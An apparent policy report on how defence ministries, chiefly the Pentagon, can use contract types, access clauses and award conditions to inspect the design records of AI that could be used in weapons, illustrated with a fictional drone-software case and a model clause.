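# Contract terms and oversight rights in defence purchases of AI that could be used in weapons

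## What oversight by contract means and why design matters

Defence ministries increasingly buy artificial intelligence from companies instead of building it themselves. A ministry can observe what a finished system does, but buying it does not automatically give the ministry the right to see how the company made it. Design evidence is the record of that work, including the training data, the faults found in testing and the changes engineers made afterwards. The buyer's access to this evidence depends largely on the agreement it signs. An access clause is a term that gives the buyer access to a developer's design records, data, tests, staff or premises. Access is a condition of award when a bidder must accept such a clause to receive the contract. Oversight by contract means using these terms to ensure that the government paying for a developer's work can inspect it. In the United States,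 the buyer is usually the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), also called the Department of War since September 2025. It may use an ordinary procurement contract or an "other transaction", a largely negotiated agreement outside the standard purchasing rules.

A buyer cannot always tell at the outset whether AI will end up in a weapon, because militaries seldom buy AI as a weapon in itself. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats AI as an enabling technology within other systems. One weapon system may contain several AI components, for example to combine sensor data, navigate or predict repairs. A military may get these components with a new vehicle, in an upgrade to an old one, or as software meant for many systems.

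In a fictional case, a defence ministry buys a start-up's vehicle-recognition software for an unarmed reconnaissance drone, so that the analysts watching its video feed miss fewer vehicles. The contract covers only reconnaissance. Later, the ministry wants to put the same software on a drone that carries explosives, where its output would help select targets.

### The six phases of a purchase

Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical military purchase into six phases. The military first assesses its operational requirements; in the drone case, it finds that analysts are overlooking vehicles. It then specifies technical requirements, such as the types of vehicle the software must recognise and the error rate it will tolerate. Third, it explores the market and invites tenders. Fourth, it evaluates the bids, negotiates and selects a supplier. It then manages the contract and delivery, and finally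 carries out a review.

The buyer's bargaining power is greatest between the specification and the signing of the contract. While several firms still want the work, the ministry can make the same demand of all of them and lose little if one withdraws. After signing, a request to see the training data changes the deal, so the supplier can refuse or charge for it. The ministry's position weakens further once units rely on the product. Goussac and Boulanin also single out specification and contracting, for a more practical reason. In the specification, a military turns general principles into requirements that it can test and write into a contract. The contract then sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for failures. Goussac and Boulanin would also use the contract to make suppliers share the documents that later legal reviews will need.

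Leverage helps a buyer only if it knows what to ask for, and Beutel (2025), in *A New Path Forward*, doubts that US agencies do. They make large software purchases only every three to five years, from firms that sell every day, and the official who signs may know the procurement rules better than the technology. Beutel also describes a shift towards software as a service, where the provider hosts the product and upgrades it on its own schedule, and the customer uses it through the cloud without taking possession of it. A ministry that bought the start-up's software this way would have no copy to take apart later unless it had negotiated for one.

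The six phases also fit AI less neatly than they fit aircraft. The US Air Force's F-35 programme began in the mid-1990s and delivered its first aircraft in 2011. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology firms, told a British parliamentary committee that AI products move in weeks or months. Britain's 2024 procurement model caps digital programmes at three years and makes "spiral development" the default, which means fielding a minimum version early and improving it in use. The phases then overlap, and there may be no single day when the design is complete and ready for inspection. An access clause therefore has to cover versions that do not exist when the parties sign it. Each new increment or renewal could restore some of the buyer's leverage, provided the buyer can still credibly threaten to switch suppliers.

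In Ukraine, military units buy directly from a catalogue of more than 1,000 products on a marketplace run by Brave1, a state defence-innovation initiative. A unit in combat is in no position to negotiate over training records, so the state's leverage comes earlier, when it decides what to fund or list. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but Goussac and Boulanin found few details of how reviewers carry it out, and outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it covers design evidence.

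### Why design choices are hard to undo

The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. It does not specify how to build software that lets an attacker meet these duties. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that engineers fill this gap when they choose training data, software architecture, test methods and the means of human oversight. They make those choices early, and reversing them is often difficult and expensive.

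Developers train the drone software on labelled images. If most of the images show armoured vehicles and very few show buses or tractors, the software will tend to misidentify buses and tractors. These errors are a nuisance for an analyst who has time to look again, but on an armed drone they affect whether the force can tell a civilian vehicle from a military one. More images of buses and tractors can fix the problem, but somebody has to collect and label them, retrain the model and repeat the tests.

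A system's architecture also affects oversight. Suppose a drone's image-recognition software outputs only the label "truck", with no confidence score, and does not save the frame it classified. Other engineers then build the drone's display and flight software around that label. Adding a confidence score later would mean changing those parts too, and investigators would have no frame to examine after a bad strike.

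Operator controls are another design choice that suits one use but not another. A surveillance display doesn't need a way to call off an attack, but a weapon does, along with a dependable link and a trained operator to use it. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the US policy on autonomous weapons, lists operator controls and auditable data sources among the things designers must get right.

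Test methods determine what anyone will know about the resulting software. Goussac and Boulanin explain that formal proofs of reliability are hard to apply to machine learning, so engineers rely on simulations and field trials, which give only a partial picture. A trial shows how the software performed in the conditions the testers chose. If the start-up tested against high-altitude daytime video, its figures are weak evidence of how the software would perform on a low approach at dusk.

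Neither Allenhöfer nor the SIPRI study puts a number on how costly later changes would be, and software is easier to alter than an airframe. Developers retrain models all the time. The stronger argument for acting early is that some evidence cannot be recovered later. A company can gather new images, but if it kept no record of where the old ones came from or which tests it abandoned, no later clause can recover that information. Because software is easy to update, the version in service a year after the contract award may also not be the one the ministry inspected at award. Allenhöfer therefore proposes that the supply contract commit manufacturers to repeated weapons reviews (the legal checks that states make of new weapons) and to the changes those reviews call for.

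The Pentagon's position, as quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, is that responsibility for using any AI tool lawfully rests with the human operator and the chain of command. That is a sound account of who answers for a strike, but it does not remove the need for design evidence, because commanders can hardly exercise judgement over a tool if nobody has told them about its typical mistakes.

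### Three kinds of oversight

"Oversight" can refer to three different relationships, and people arguing about military AI often switch between them. A buyer checks a developer when it inspects training data or runs its own tests. Outsiders check the buyer when a legislature demands incident reports, an auditor examines the files, a court hears a case or the public asks questions. A developer checks the buyer when it uses the contract to limit what the system may do, or keeps the technical means to switch the system off.

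An agreement can provide for any one of these without the others. The start-up could hand over its entire training set without gaining any say over what the drone carries, or forbid weapons use without telling the ministry anything new about the data.

US policy in 2026 strengthened the government's check on AI developers while removing much of their check on the government. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders rigorous testing and evaluation of AI for national security. It also directs agencies to ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade a system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum came amid the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which had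 refused to drop safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Requiring approval for material changes also prevents a vendor from quietly replacing the version the buyer tested.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit government use. The memorandum's text is somewhat narrower. It concerns companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, and agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. A single request for a use limit would not clearly meet that test, but a cautious vendor might still avoid making one.

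Outsiders' access depends on the buyer's. Congress can get from the Pentagon only the records that the Pentagon has or may demand from its suppliers, so a weak access clause limits legislators too. Even a strong clause does not guarantee that legislators will see anything, because a ministry with full access to a design can still keep all of it secret.

### Autonomous weapons and potential weapons use

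Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" by itself after somebody has switched it on. The definition, given in full in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as the weapons can proceed without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these definitions depend on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication. A crude device can therefore count as autonomous even when a very advanced one does not.

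Such weapons may already be in use. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the V2U, a Russian munition deployed in February 2025 that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande are less clear in *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. They write in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

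States have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, and small differences in wording can affect whether recognition software is covered. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a United Nations group of government experts, describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. Because a system must do all three to meet this definition, some delegations feared that including "identify" would narrow it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the group's chair restored the word but added a paragraph to address that fear. The text of a US Senate bill published by the U.S. Congress uses "identify, select, or engage". With "or", an armed drone that identified vehicles by itself could count as autonomous even if a person chose which one to hit.

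Bondar and Mande would go further by counting targeting software itself as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets by commanding a munition. The start-up's product would still fall outside that definition, because it only recognises vehicles. But once another company connects it to a weapon, its errors become targeting errors. The Pentagon's wording may also change, since the June memorandum gave officials 90 days to update the directive that contains it.

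A broader category than "autonomous weapon" is more useful for purchasing. AI has a potential weapons use if it could foreseeably help to find, identify, select, track or engage a target, whatever purpose the contract names and whether or not a person makes the final decision. Vehicle recognition software clearly qualifies, as does software that merges sensor feeds into a picture of the battlefield, but payroll software does not. Software that predicts when a missile launcher needs repair is a closer case, but it falls outside the category as long as its output does not affect what the launcher fires at.

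The ministry in the drone case is buying software that could be used in a weapon, though it has no weapon in mind and the start-up may never have considered one. The ministry has the most leverage before it awards the contract, but it may need the design evidence years later. The central question is what the two must agree at award so that the ministry can still examine the design if the software later helps to select targets.

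## What each kind of agreement lets the government inspect and enforce

If the ministry in the drone case were the Pentagon, it could acquire the start-up's software in at least four ways. It could negotiate a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the purchasing rulebook for US federal agencies, or buy the software as a commercial product under Part 12 of that rulebook. It could fund a prototype through an other transaction agreement (OT). Or it could buy a finished drone from an integrator, a company that builds other firms' AI into its own product, without signing anything with the start-up. Even for the same code, the Pentagon's initial inspection rights would depend on how it bought the software, and it would have to negotiate for any others.

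Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that when an agency buys AI on commercial terms, the vendor's usage restrictions are the starting point. Those terms also make it hard for the agency to obtain audit rights or information about the system. Public argument has mostly concerned the restrictions, but Tillipman considers the government's lack of protections the more serious problem.

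The rules are also changing. In fiscal 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains the rulebook, issued a replacement text for every part, for agencies to adopt as "deviations" until permanent rules follow. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* required Pentagon contracting officers to use the new Part 12 from 1 February 2026. The council proposed permanent rules on 23 June 2026, several of which go further than the deviations, according to Pillsbury's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. Without any extra negotiated terms, the four routes compare as follows.

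| | Negotiated FAR contract | Commercial purchase (Part 12) | Prototype OT | AI through an integrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Before acceptance, traditionally including during manufacture | What the vendor has tendered for acceptance | As negotiated | The integrator's product |
| Design records | As negotiated, with the most room to ask | Generally only what the vendor gives the public | As negotiated | What the integrator holds or can demand |
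| Audit | Cost data on many contracts | Congress's auditors, above a small-purchase threshold | Congress's auditors above $5 million, with exceptions | Depends on the main agreement |
| Changes | Government can direct them | Only by written agreement | As negotiated | Integrator may need the developer's consent |
| Disputes | Process set by statute; contractor keeps working | Process set by statute; contractor keeps working | As negotiated | Separate terms for integrator and developer |
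| Termination | Government can end it alone | Government can end it alone | As negotiated; some let the contractor withdraw | Separate terms for integrator and developer |

### Negotiated FAR contracts

Part 15 of the FAR gives an agency the most freedom to write its own terms on transparency, data and use. Contracting under it is also slow and laborious, and Tillipman reports that agencies often avoid it when they want AI quickly. For goods made to order, the standard inspection clause has traditionally let the government inspect during manufacture as well as on delivery. Of the default rules, this clause comes closest to letting the government see the development process, but it does not give the government a right to the developer's records.

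The other strength of this route is financial oversight. In *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, Pentagon officials said that many noncommercial contracts must follow federal cost accounting standards, that contractors may have to support their prices with extra data, and that officials find it easier to bring in the Pentagon's own auditors. However, an auditor can check how many hours the start-up billed for labelling images without learning which images it labelled. Cost records may still give an investigator leads, such as an invoice indicating that a test campaign took place.

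The government also has powers that an ordinary customer lacks. It can direct changes to the work and end the contract for its own convenience (Tillipman, *Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026). An agency could use its power to direct changes to order further tests after award and settle the price later, whereas a commercial buyer would first need the vendor's consent.

### Commercial purchases under Part 12

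Tillipman calls Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) the most common route for federal AI purchases. Part 12's rewritten text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, requires agencies to buy commercial products and services whenever these meet their needs.

Pentagon contracting officers may treat anything a nontraditional contractor sells as commercial, even if it does not meet the usual definition. A nontraditional contractor is a firm that has not recently done defence work under the full cost accounting rules. The start-up would probably qualify, so Part 12 could cover its drone software even if no civilian customer had ever bought it.

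Commercial status can also be hard to remove. Once a contracting officer has formally determined that a product is commercial, later Pentagon purchases of it must normally use Part 12 too, unless the head of the contracting activity (the senior official in charge of the buying organisation) decides otherwise. The Pentagon exempts items that were treated as commercial only because of who sold them. If it bought other software a second time, now for an armed drone, it would again start from commercial terms.

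Those terms give the buyer only a narrow right to inspect, late in the purchase. The standard clause, set out in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025), lets the government inspect or test what the vendor has tendered for acceptance. Until then, agencies are to let vendors use their own quality systems for products as far as practicable, and to rely on vendors for all testing of services. The vendor of a hosted AI service would therefore do all the testing before acceptance, and the standard clause does not require it to give the government the results. When the government pays by the hour, however, a variant of the clause lets it inspect materials and services "at all places and times before acceptance".

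Design records are harder still to get. Under Part 12, agencies generally must not require a software vendor to supply technical information that it does not customarily give the public. A vendor that shows its ordinary customers no training records can therefore usually refuse to show them to the Pentagon. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and a willing vendor can agree to more. But a contracting officer needs an approved deviation to add a non-standard clause, unless the agency's own supplement to the FAR calls for it. The Pentagon could make access much easier by adding a standard AI clause to its defence supplement, because contracting officers would no longer need permission each time.

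Whether the government can enforce a demand for access can also depend on where the buyer writes it. If two parts of a commercial contract conflict, the standard clause ranks them, and the specification comes last. Addenda rank well above it, and under Part 12 the vendor's software licence should be in an addendum. If the Pentagon put a demand for test records in the specification, and the start-up's licence said that customers receive no internal test data, the licence would prevail. The buyer can avoid this by putting the access clause in the contract schedule, which ranks first, or in an addendum that expressly overrides the licence.

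After acceptance, the government can act on a defect only within a reasonable time after it found or should have found the defect, and before the item's condition changes substantially, unless the defect caused the change. It is unclear how the limit on changes in condition would apply to a model that its developer retrains every month. The vendor also warrants that the product is fit for "the particular purpose described in this contract". In the drone case that purpose is reconnaissance, so the warranty would be little help if the software later misidentified a bus as a target.

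In some purchases, the government has even less room to negotiate. Many agencies get AI as a feature added to office software they already license, and they cannot renegotiate the AI terms without reopening the whole deal. Others order from a government-wide schedule of contracts whose terms the General Services Administration has negotiated. In both cases, as Tillipman explained for Washington Technology, the earlier terms usually prevail. The official who later needs design evidence may have had no part in negotiating those terms.

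### How a prototype OT works

Congress first allowed a Pentagon research agency to use other transactions (OTs) in 1989 and has widened the authority since. The Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon's OT obligations grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. Prototypes accounted for over $16 billion of the 2024 figure and production for about $2 billion. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made OTs the default for programmes on the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's process for delivering software in rapid increments. The Pentagon is therefore likely to buy much of its new military AI through OTs.

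Two sections of title 10 of the U.S. Code provide the main authority. Section 4021 covers research, from basic to advanced. Section 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, covers prototypes, probably including the drone software. A prototype project must be directly relevant to making Pentagon personnel more effective or to improving equipment that the forces use or may buy. "Prototype" is a broad term that includes pilots of commercial technology, agile software development and demonstrations of operational usefulness.

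The project must then meet one of four conditions:

- at least one nontraditional contractor or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
- every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- the agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify an OT.

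Cost sharing is only one way to qualify. The start-up could qualify without contributing anything, while a large traditional contractor working alone would have to provide a third of the money or obtain the special finding. Money that a firm spent before the agreement took effect mostly does not count towards its share. The first condition is easy to meet in practice. According to GAO, about 94 per cent of OT obligations from fiscal 2021 to 2024 went to agreements that recorded significant nontraditional participation.

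The level of approval rises with the expected cost, including options. Up to $100 million, section 4022 requires no special finding. Between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting activity must find in writing that the project meets the conditions and that using an OT is essential to its success. Above $500 million, the senior procurement executive must find that an OT is essential to critical national security objectives, and the congressional defence committees must get 30 days' notice. At three agencies, including the Defense Innovation Unit, the director makes these findings. None of the findings concerns access to the design, so an official could properly approve a $400 million AI prototype under an agreement that gave the Pentagon no right to see training records.

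The Pentagon must use competition as far as practicable to choose who builds the prototype. If it did, and the participants complete the prototype successfully, it can award them the production work without another competition. That follow-on award may be another OT or a FAR contract, and it can cover "continued or expanded use" of the result. If the award exceeds $100 million, a senior official must make a written finding, and the Pentagon must notify the committees when it makes the award. An OT may also allow the government to give the prototype to another contractor as government-furnished equipment. The start-up's software could then be used in a different company's drone under an agreement that the start-up did not sign.

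Production OTs already cover equipment that helps soldiers find targets. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production OT worth up to $21.9 billion for a modified commercial augmented-reality headset, meant partly to improve target acquisition. GAO reports that the headset had hardware and software problems and that the Army later cut back the programme.

### Why an OT needs its own access clause

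GAO describes an OT negotiation as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". A FAR contract comes with standard clauses that apply even if neither side thought about them. Because an OT doesn't, the Pentagon may have no right to see training data or test logs if the agreement doesn't mention them. It could still ask for them, and other federal law would still apply, but the developer could decline without breaching the agreement.

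Much therefore depends on the agreements officer, the official who negotiates the OT. One part of the Pentagon told GAO that it had turned down some requests for production OTs because it lacked experienced agreements officers. Published guidance is a poor substitute for that experience. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an invented AI programme through the planning phase of the software pathway. They found weak or missing guidance on governing training data, tracing how a model was made, and deciding when to retrain it. Other Pentagon documents cover some of this, but programme offices have to find and interpret them on their own. Officials are instructed to prefer the kind of agreement with the fewest default protections, but the pathway's own rules include little guidance on which AI protections to add.

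An OT can contain a stronger access clause than a commercial FAR contract, because FAR Part 12's limits on what agencies may demand do not apply to OTs. Drafting takes time, though. According to GAO, the Pentagon's July 2023 *Other Transactions Guide* calls it a myth that OTs are always faster, since the parties may have to negotiate every term.

As in other purchases, the Pentagon's leverage falls after the award. Once one firm has a working prototype, the Pentagon's main reason to use follow-on authority is that it can skip a new competition. Officials who then demand training records from that firm must be willing to spend time on a new competition or go without the product. But the Pentagon can also withhold the production award, which may be worth far more to the developer than the prototype. The noncompetitive award depends on successful completion of the prototype project as the other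 transaction (OT) agreement defines it, so the agreement can make delivery of the design records part of completion.

Switching to a FAR contract for production only partly helps. Ten of the 18 weapon programmes that GAO examined had switched or planned to, mostly for better protection and a clearer view of costs. GAO chose the 18 from a few Army and space portfolios, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. The new contract restores the standard clauses, but any records that the prototype team never kept will still be missing. If the Pentagon buys the finished software under FAR Part 12, it may still get commercial terms.

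Nobody knows how often prototypes follow each path, because the Pentagon does not systematically track FAR production contracts that grew out of OTs. It collects the data by hand for an annual report to Congress. GAO found that only seven of the 48 contracts listed as such for fiscal 2023 were FAR production contracts, and most of the others were OTs. The Pentagon attributed the errors to a data field it had left out of its request, and it accepted GAO's recommendation to build a proper tracking system.

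### The Comptroller General's access

The one right of access to records that Section 4022 requires belongs to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO and works for Congress. A prototype OT with total payments above $5 million must include a clause letting the Comptroller General examine the records of any party and of "any entity that participates in the performance of the agreement". The statute does not limit this to financial records, so an examiner could in principle ask for test logs.

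The exceptions benefit the newcomers that OTs are meant to attract. A firm is exempt if it made no other agreement giving a government body audit access in the year before the OT. If its only government agreements that year were OTs or cooperative agreements (a form of research funding), the Comptroller General may examine only the types of records that those agreements opened to audit. The head of the contracting activity can waive the clause in the public interest after notifying Congress and the Comptroller General of the reasons. The Comptroller General's right to examine records ends three years after the final payment.

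Suppose the start-up's first government deal is an $8 million OT. The start-up has given nobody in government audit access in the past year, so the law does not require the audit clause to cover it. If the OT included the clause anyway, and the ministry armed the drone four years after the last payment, the audit right would already have lapsed.

Commercial FAR contracts above the small-purchase threshold carry a similar right, without the exception for newcomers. It covers the contractor's "directly pertinent records" in any form, usually for three years after final payment. Under the Department of Energy text, the contractor need not create or keep any record that it does not keep in the ordinary course of business or by law. If the start-up routinely deletes the results of failed tests, the government cannot examine them. An access clause for design evidence therefore has to require the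 contractor to keep the records as well as let the government see them.

### AI supplied through an integrator

When the government buys AI as part of another company's product, its contractual rights are against the integrator that signed the agreement. The developer may have only a commercial licence with the integrator, and Tillipman notes that this licence can contain quite different rights and remedies. Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon both through a direct other transaction (OT) agreement and through Palantir's Maven Smart System on classified networks. The Pentagon may therefore have different rights over the same model depending on whether it gets the model from the developer or inside an integrator's platform.

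If a drone maker licenses the start-up's software on terms that keep the training data secret, the Pentagon can still test the drone. If the Pentagon's contract with the drone maker provides for access to records, it can also demand whatever the drone maker holds, which may be a compiled program and a manual. If the drone maker has promised training records that it cannot get, it is in breach, and the Pentagon can refuse the drone or claim money, though neither remedy would get it the records.

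The usual solution is a flow-down, a duty on the main contractor to put the same term into its subcontracts. It works best if the integrator knows about it before signing the developer's licence, since otherwise it has to reopen a settled deal. Part 12 makes this situation common by telling agencies to have contractors at every tier use commercial components as far as practicable, so the developer is likely to be a firm used to commercial terms. The Comptroller General's clause in a large OT can cover that developer as a participant in the work, subject to the same exceptions, but it gives the Pentagon's own testers no access.

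Some OT money goes to consortia, which are standing groups of companies, universities and nonprofits that receive it through a management organisation. From fiscal 2021 to 2024, about half of the Pentagon's prototype OT obligations went through consortia. GAO found that 395 of 2,431 relevant records from fiscal 2023 and 2024 listed the management organisation as the vendor instead of the member doing the work. Agreements officers have the right names in their own files, but anyone relying on the federal database might not know whose design records to ask for.

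### What the buyer can do if a developer refuses

The government's simplest response is to refuse the work. Under the standard commercial clause, a vendor may offer only items that conform to the contract. If they don't conform, the government can demand repair or replacement at no extra cost, and if that fails it can seek a lower price. These remedies help with design evidence only if the contract requires the design records. If the contract requires only software that recognises vehicles within a stated error rate, software that does so conforms even if the vendor withholds those records.

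The buyer can also withhold money. An OT can divide the price into milestone payments and make one of them depend on the firm handing over records. The start-up might receive a fifth of the price only after government engineers had the list of data sources and the results of failed tests. A small firm that needs cash will have a strong reason to comply, but that reason weakens with each payment, so a sensible schedule leaves a substantial sum until the end.

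More drastically, the government can terminate a FAR contract for its own convenience or because the contractor has failed to perform, the two main grounds in Crowell's *FAR Part 49 Crosswalk*. Before terminating a commercial contract for cause, it must normally give the vendor notice and a chance to fix the problem. If it terminates one for convenience, it pays for the work done plus reasonable charges, and the termination clause gives it no right to audit the vendor's records. For other FAR contracts, Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* reports that the 2026 proposals would make audits of termination settlements optional.

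Pentagon officials told GAO that some OTs let a contractor withdraw without the government's consent. Under such an OT, a developer that objected to a request for records could withdraw instead of complying, unless the agreement required it to keep and disclose records even after termination.

Ending an agreement is a poor way to get information, because the buyer loses the software and still lacks the records. The buyer may also depend too heavily on the software to threaten to end the agreement. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that military commanders had come to rely so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

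If neither side backs down, the type of agreement determines how the dispute proceeds. The Contract Disputes Act governs FAR contracts, including commercial ones. The contractor must generally keep working while the dispute is open, and the remedy is usually money, which may come months or years later. The duty to keep working protects military operations, since the start-up could not stop supporting the drone software over an unpaid invoice. It does less to secure access to records, because the developer could keep delivering updates while contesting whether the access clause covered, say, a test series it had abandoned.

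The Act does not apply to OTs. According to Tillipman, the Pentagon's guide allows the parties to copy the Act's procedures but does not require them to. If the agreement does not cover disputes, it may be unclear who decides them, how soon, and whether the developer must keep working in the meantime. A well-prepared buyer can also use this freedom to negotiate a better process than the standard one. For example, the two sides could agree that the developer will give any disputed records to a neutral technical expert within ten days, and that they will argue about payment afterwards.

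## Making access to the design process a condition of award

A buyer can avoid later arguments over records by settling access in the solicitation, the document that invites bids and explains how the buyer will judge them. The buyer can make access a pass-or-fail requirement, which rules out any bidder that refuses it. Alternatively, the buyer can score bidders on the access they offer, in which case a bidder that offers none can make up the points on other criteria.

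Allenhöfer's Lieber Institute article argues for using both. States are still debating new rules for military AI, but they already run tenders, and the criteria they set influence what companies develop. Sound training data and thorough testing cost money, so a company that invests in them is at a disadvantage if ministries reward only price, delivery dates and technical performance. Allenhöfer would therefore break the law of armed conflict down into criteria that evaluators can verify, exclude any product that does not comply, and give extra points for explainability, traceability, robustness and auditability. If several large buyers adopted similar criteria, companies might apply them to everything they sell, much as EU regulation has changed products sold outside Europe.

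That last step is a prediction, and Allenhöfer gives no example of a tender that changed a design in this way. It also depends on large buyers acting together, but the largest of them, the United States, now tells its agencies to buy on commercial terms whenever they can. A small calculation shows a more immediate weakness in awarding points for auditability.

### How a bidder can refuse access and still win

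Suppose the ministry in the drone case receives two bids. The start-up accepts most of the access the ministry wants. An established rival has better software at a lower price but refuses to open its records. The ministry allots 50 points to recognition performance, 40 to price and 10 to access.

| Criterion | Points available | Rival | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition performance | 50 | 45 | 35 |
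| Price | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| Access to the design | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 71 |

The rival wins by ten points, and the ministry gets no access to the design process, even though access was one of its published criteria.

The ministry could give access a larger share of the points. The rival earned 90 per cent of the points for performance and price and none for access, while the start-up earned 70 per cent for performance and price and 80 per cent for access. If access makes up a share *w* of the total, the rival scores 90(1 − *w*) and the start-up scores 70(1 − *w*) + 80*w*. These are equal when *w* is 0.2, so the start-up wins only if access carries more than a fifth of the points. If the rival had led by 40 percentage points on performance and price instead of 20, access would have had to carry more than a third. The ministry has to publish its weights before it sees the bids,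 so it would have to guess the size of that lead.

A pass-or-fail rule removes the guesswork. The ministry first asks whether each bidder accepts the access clause. The rival does not, so the ministry sets its bid aside and the start-up wins. The ministry then pays more for software that recognises vehicles less well, and poor recognition can also get people killed. But the rival may accept the clause once it knows the rule, because it could lose ten points and still win, whereas refusing now rules it out. If every bidder refuses, the ministry has to relax the requirement or go without the software.

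The two methods also work well together. The ministry could require a minimum level of access, such as a list of data sources and all test results, and give points for anything beyond that, such as permission to examine samples of the training images. In Allenhöfer's scheme, by contrast, auditability only earns points. However, its legal criteria are compulsory, and evaluators can hardly verify that a product meets them without seeing some of its records, so the scheme already seems to require some access.

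Good software and openness may conflict less in practice than they do in the table. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, tried out a set of responsible AI worksheets with 11 vendors. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* reports a correlation between a company's grasp of responsible AI and its overall performance, and recommends letting bidders compete on responsible AI in their proposals. With so few vendors and no published figures, this is only a hint that the more open bidder may often be the better one.

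The choice between the two methods also depends on the kind of agreement. Because FAR Part 12 limits demands for records, a pass-or-fail rule fits better in a negotiated contract or an OT. A scored criterion invites disclosure without requiring it, so it may be easier to reconcile with the commercial rules. The buyer must then write whatever disclosure the winner offered into the contract, because otherwise the winner has earned points for an unenforceable promise.

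Some purchases have no requirements that a bidder could fail. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, found that companies sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had stated no specific need for it. An agency in that position can still set conditions before it signs or at the next renewal. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a White House budget office memorandum on buying large language models, tells agencies to add its terms to existing contracts, where practicable, before they exercise any option to extend them.

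### Turning principles into requirements

A pass-or-fail rule works only if evaluators can tell which bidders fail. Goussac and Boulanin therefore caution that militaries must turn their principles into "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before they invite bids. For example, one of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation", according to McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field* (2026). Any bidder could agree to that, and the ministry would struggle to prove that a bidder had not complied.

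For the drone software, the ministry could instead require each bidder to do two things:

- list the source of every set of training images, with the number of images of each type of vehicle;
- hand over the results of every test it ran on the version it is offering, including the tests that the software failed.

An evaluator can see at once whether a bid contains the list and the results. After the award, an inspector can compare both with the company's files.

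Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish such expectations for all suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and test protocols. Companies could then design to meet them from the start, and both sides would spend less time on document requests. Goussac and Boulanin admit this is hard because machine learning systems are opaque, companies guard their algorithms, and a fixed requirement can quickly become outdated as a system changes.

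They also warn that demanding assurances from a supplier is different from verifying them, which takes either in-house experts or outside evaluators whom the state trusts. If nobody at the ministry can interpret test logs, requiring them shows only which bidders are willing to accept the requirement. The ministry should therefore decide who will read the records before deciding which to require.

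### An access clause for the drone software

In plain words, a clause for the drone case might read as follows.

1. The ministry's engineers, testers and legal reviewers may inspect how the supplier designed the software. So may outside experts whom the ministry appoints, provided they sign a confidentiality agreement and do not work for a competitor.
2. Inspectors may examine the sources of the training images, the number of images of each type of vehicle, the labelling instructions, all test results, the list of known faults and the record of changes. They may question the engineers who did the work. This clause does not cover source code or model weights.
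3. The supplier will create these records as it works. It will keep them for as long as the ministry uses the software and for ten years afterwards.
4. The ministry may inspect before it accepts the first version and once a year after that.
5. Inspectors will work at the supplier's premises or in a secure room that both sides have agreed on. They may take away copies of test results and fault lists.
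6. The ministry may inspect again, at 15 working days' notice, if the supplier retrains the model, if the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in service, or if the ministry plans to connect the software to a weapon or use its output to select targets.
7. The supplier will put the same terms into its contracts with any company that collects or labels images for the software, or trains or tests the model.
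8. The ministry will use the records only to test, review and investigate the software. It will ask the supplier before showing them to anyone not named in paragraph 1, unless the law requires disclosure.
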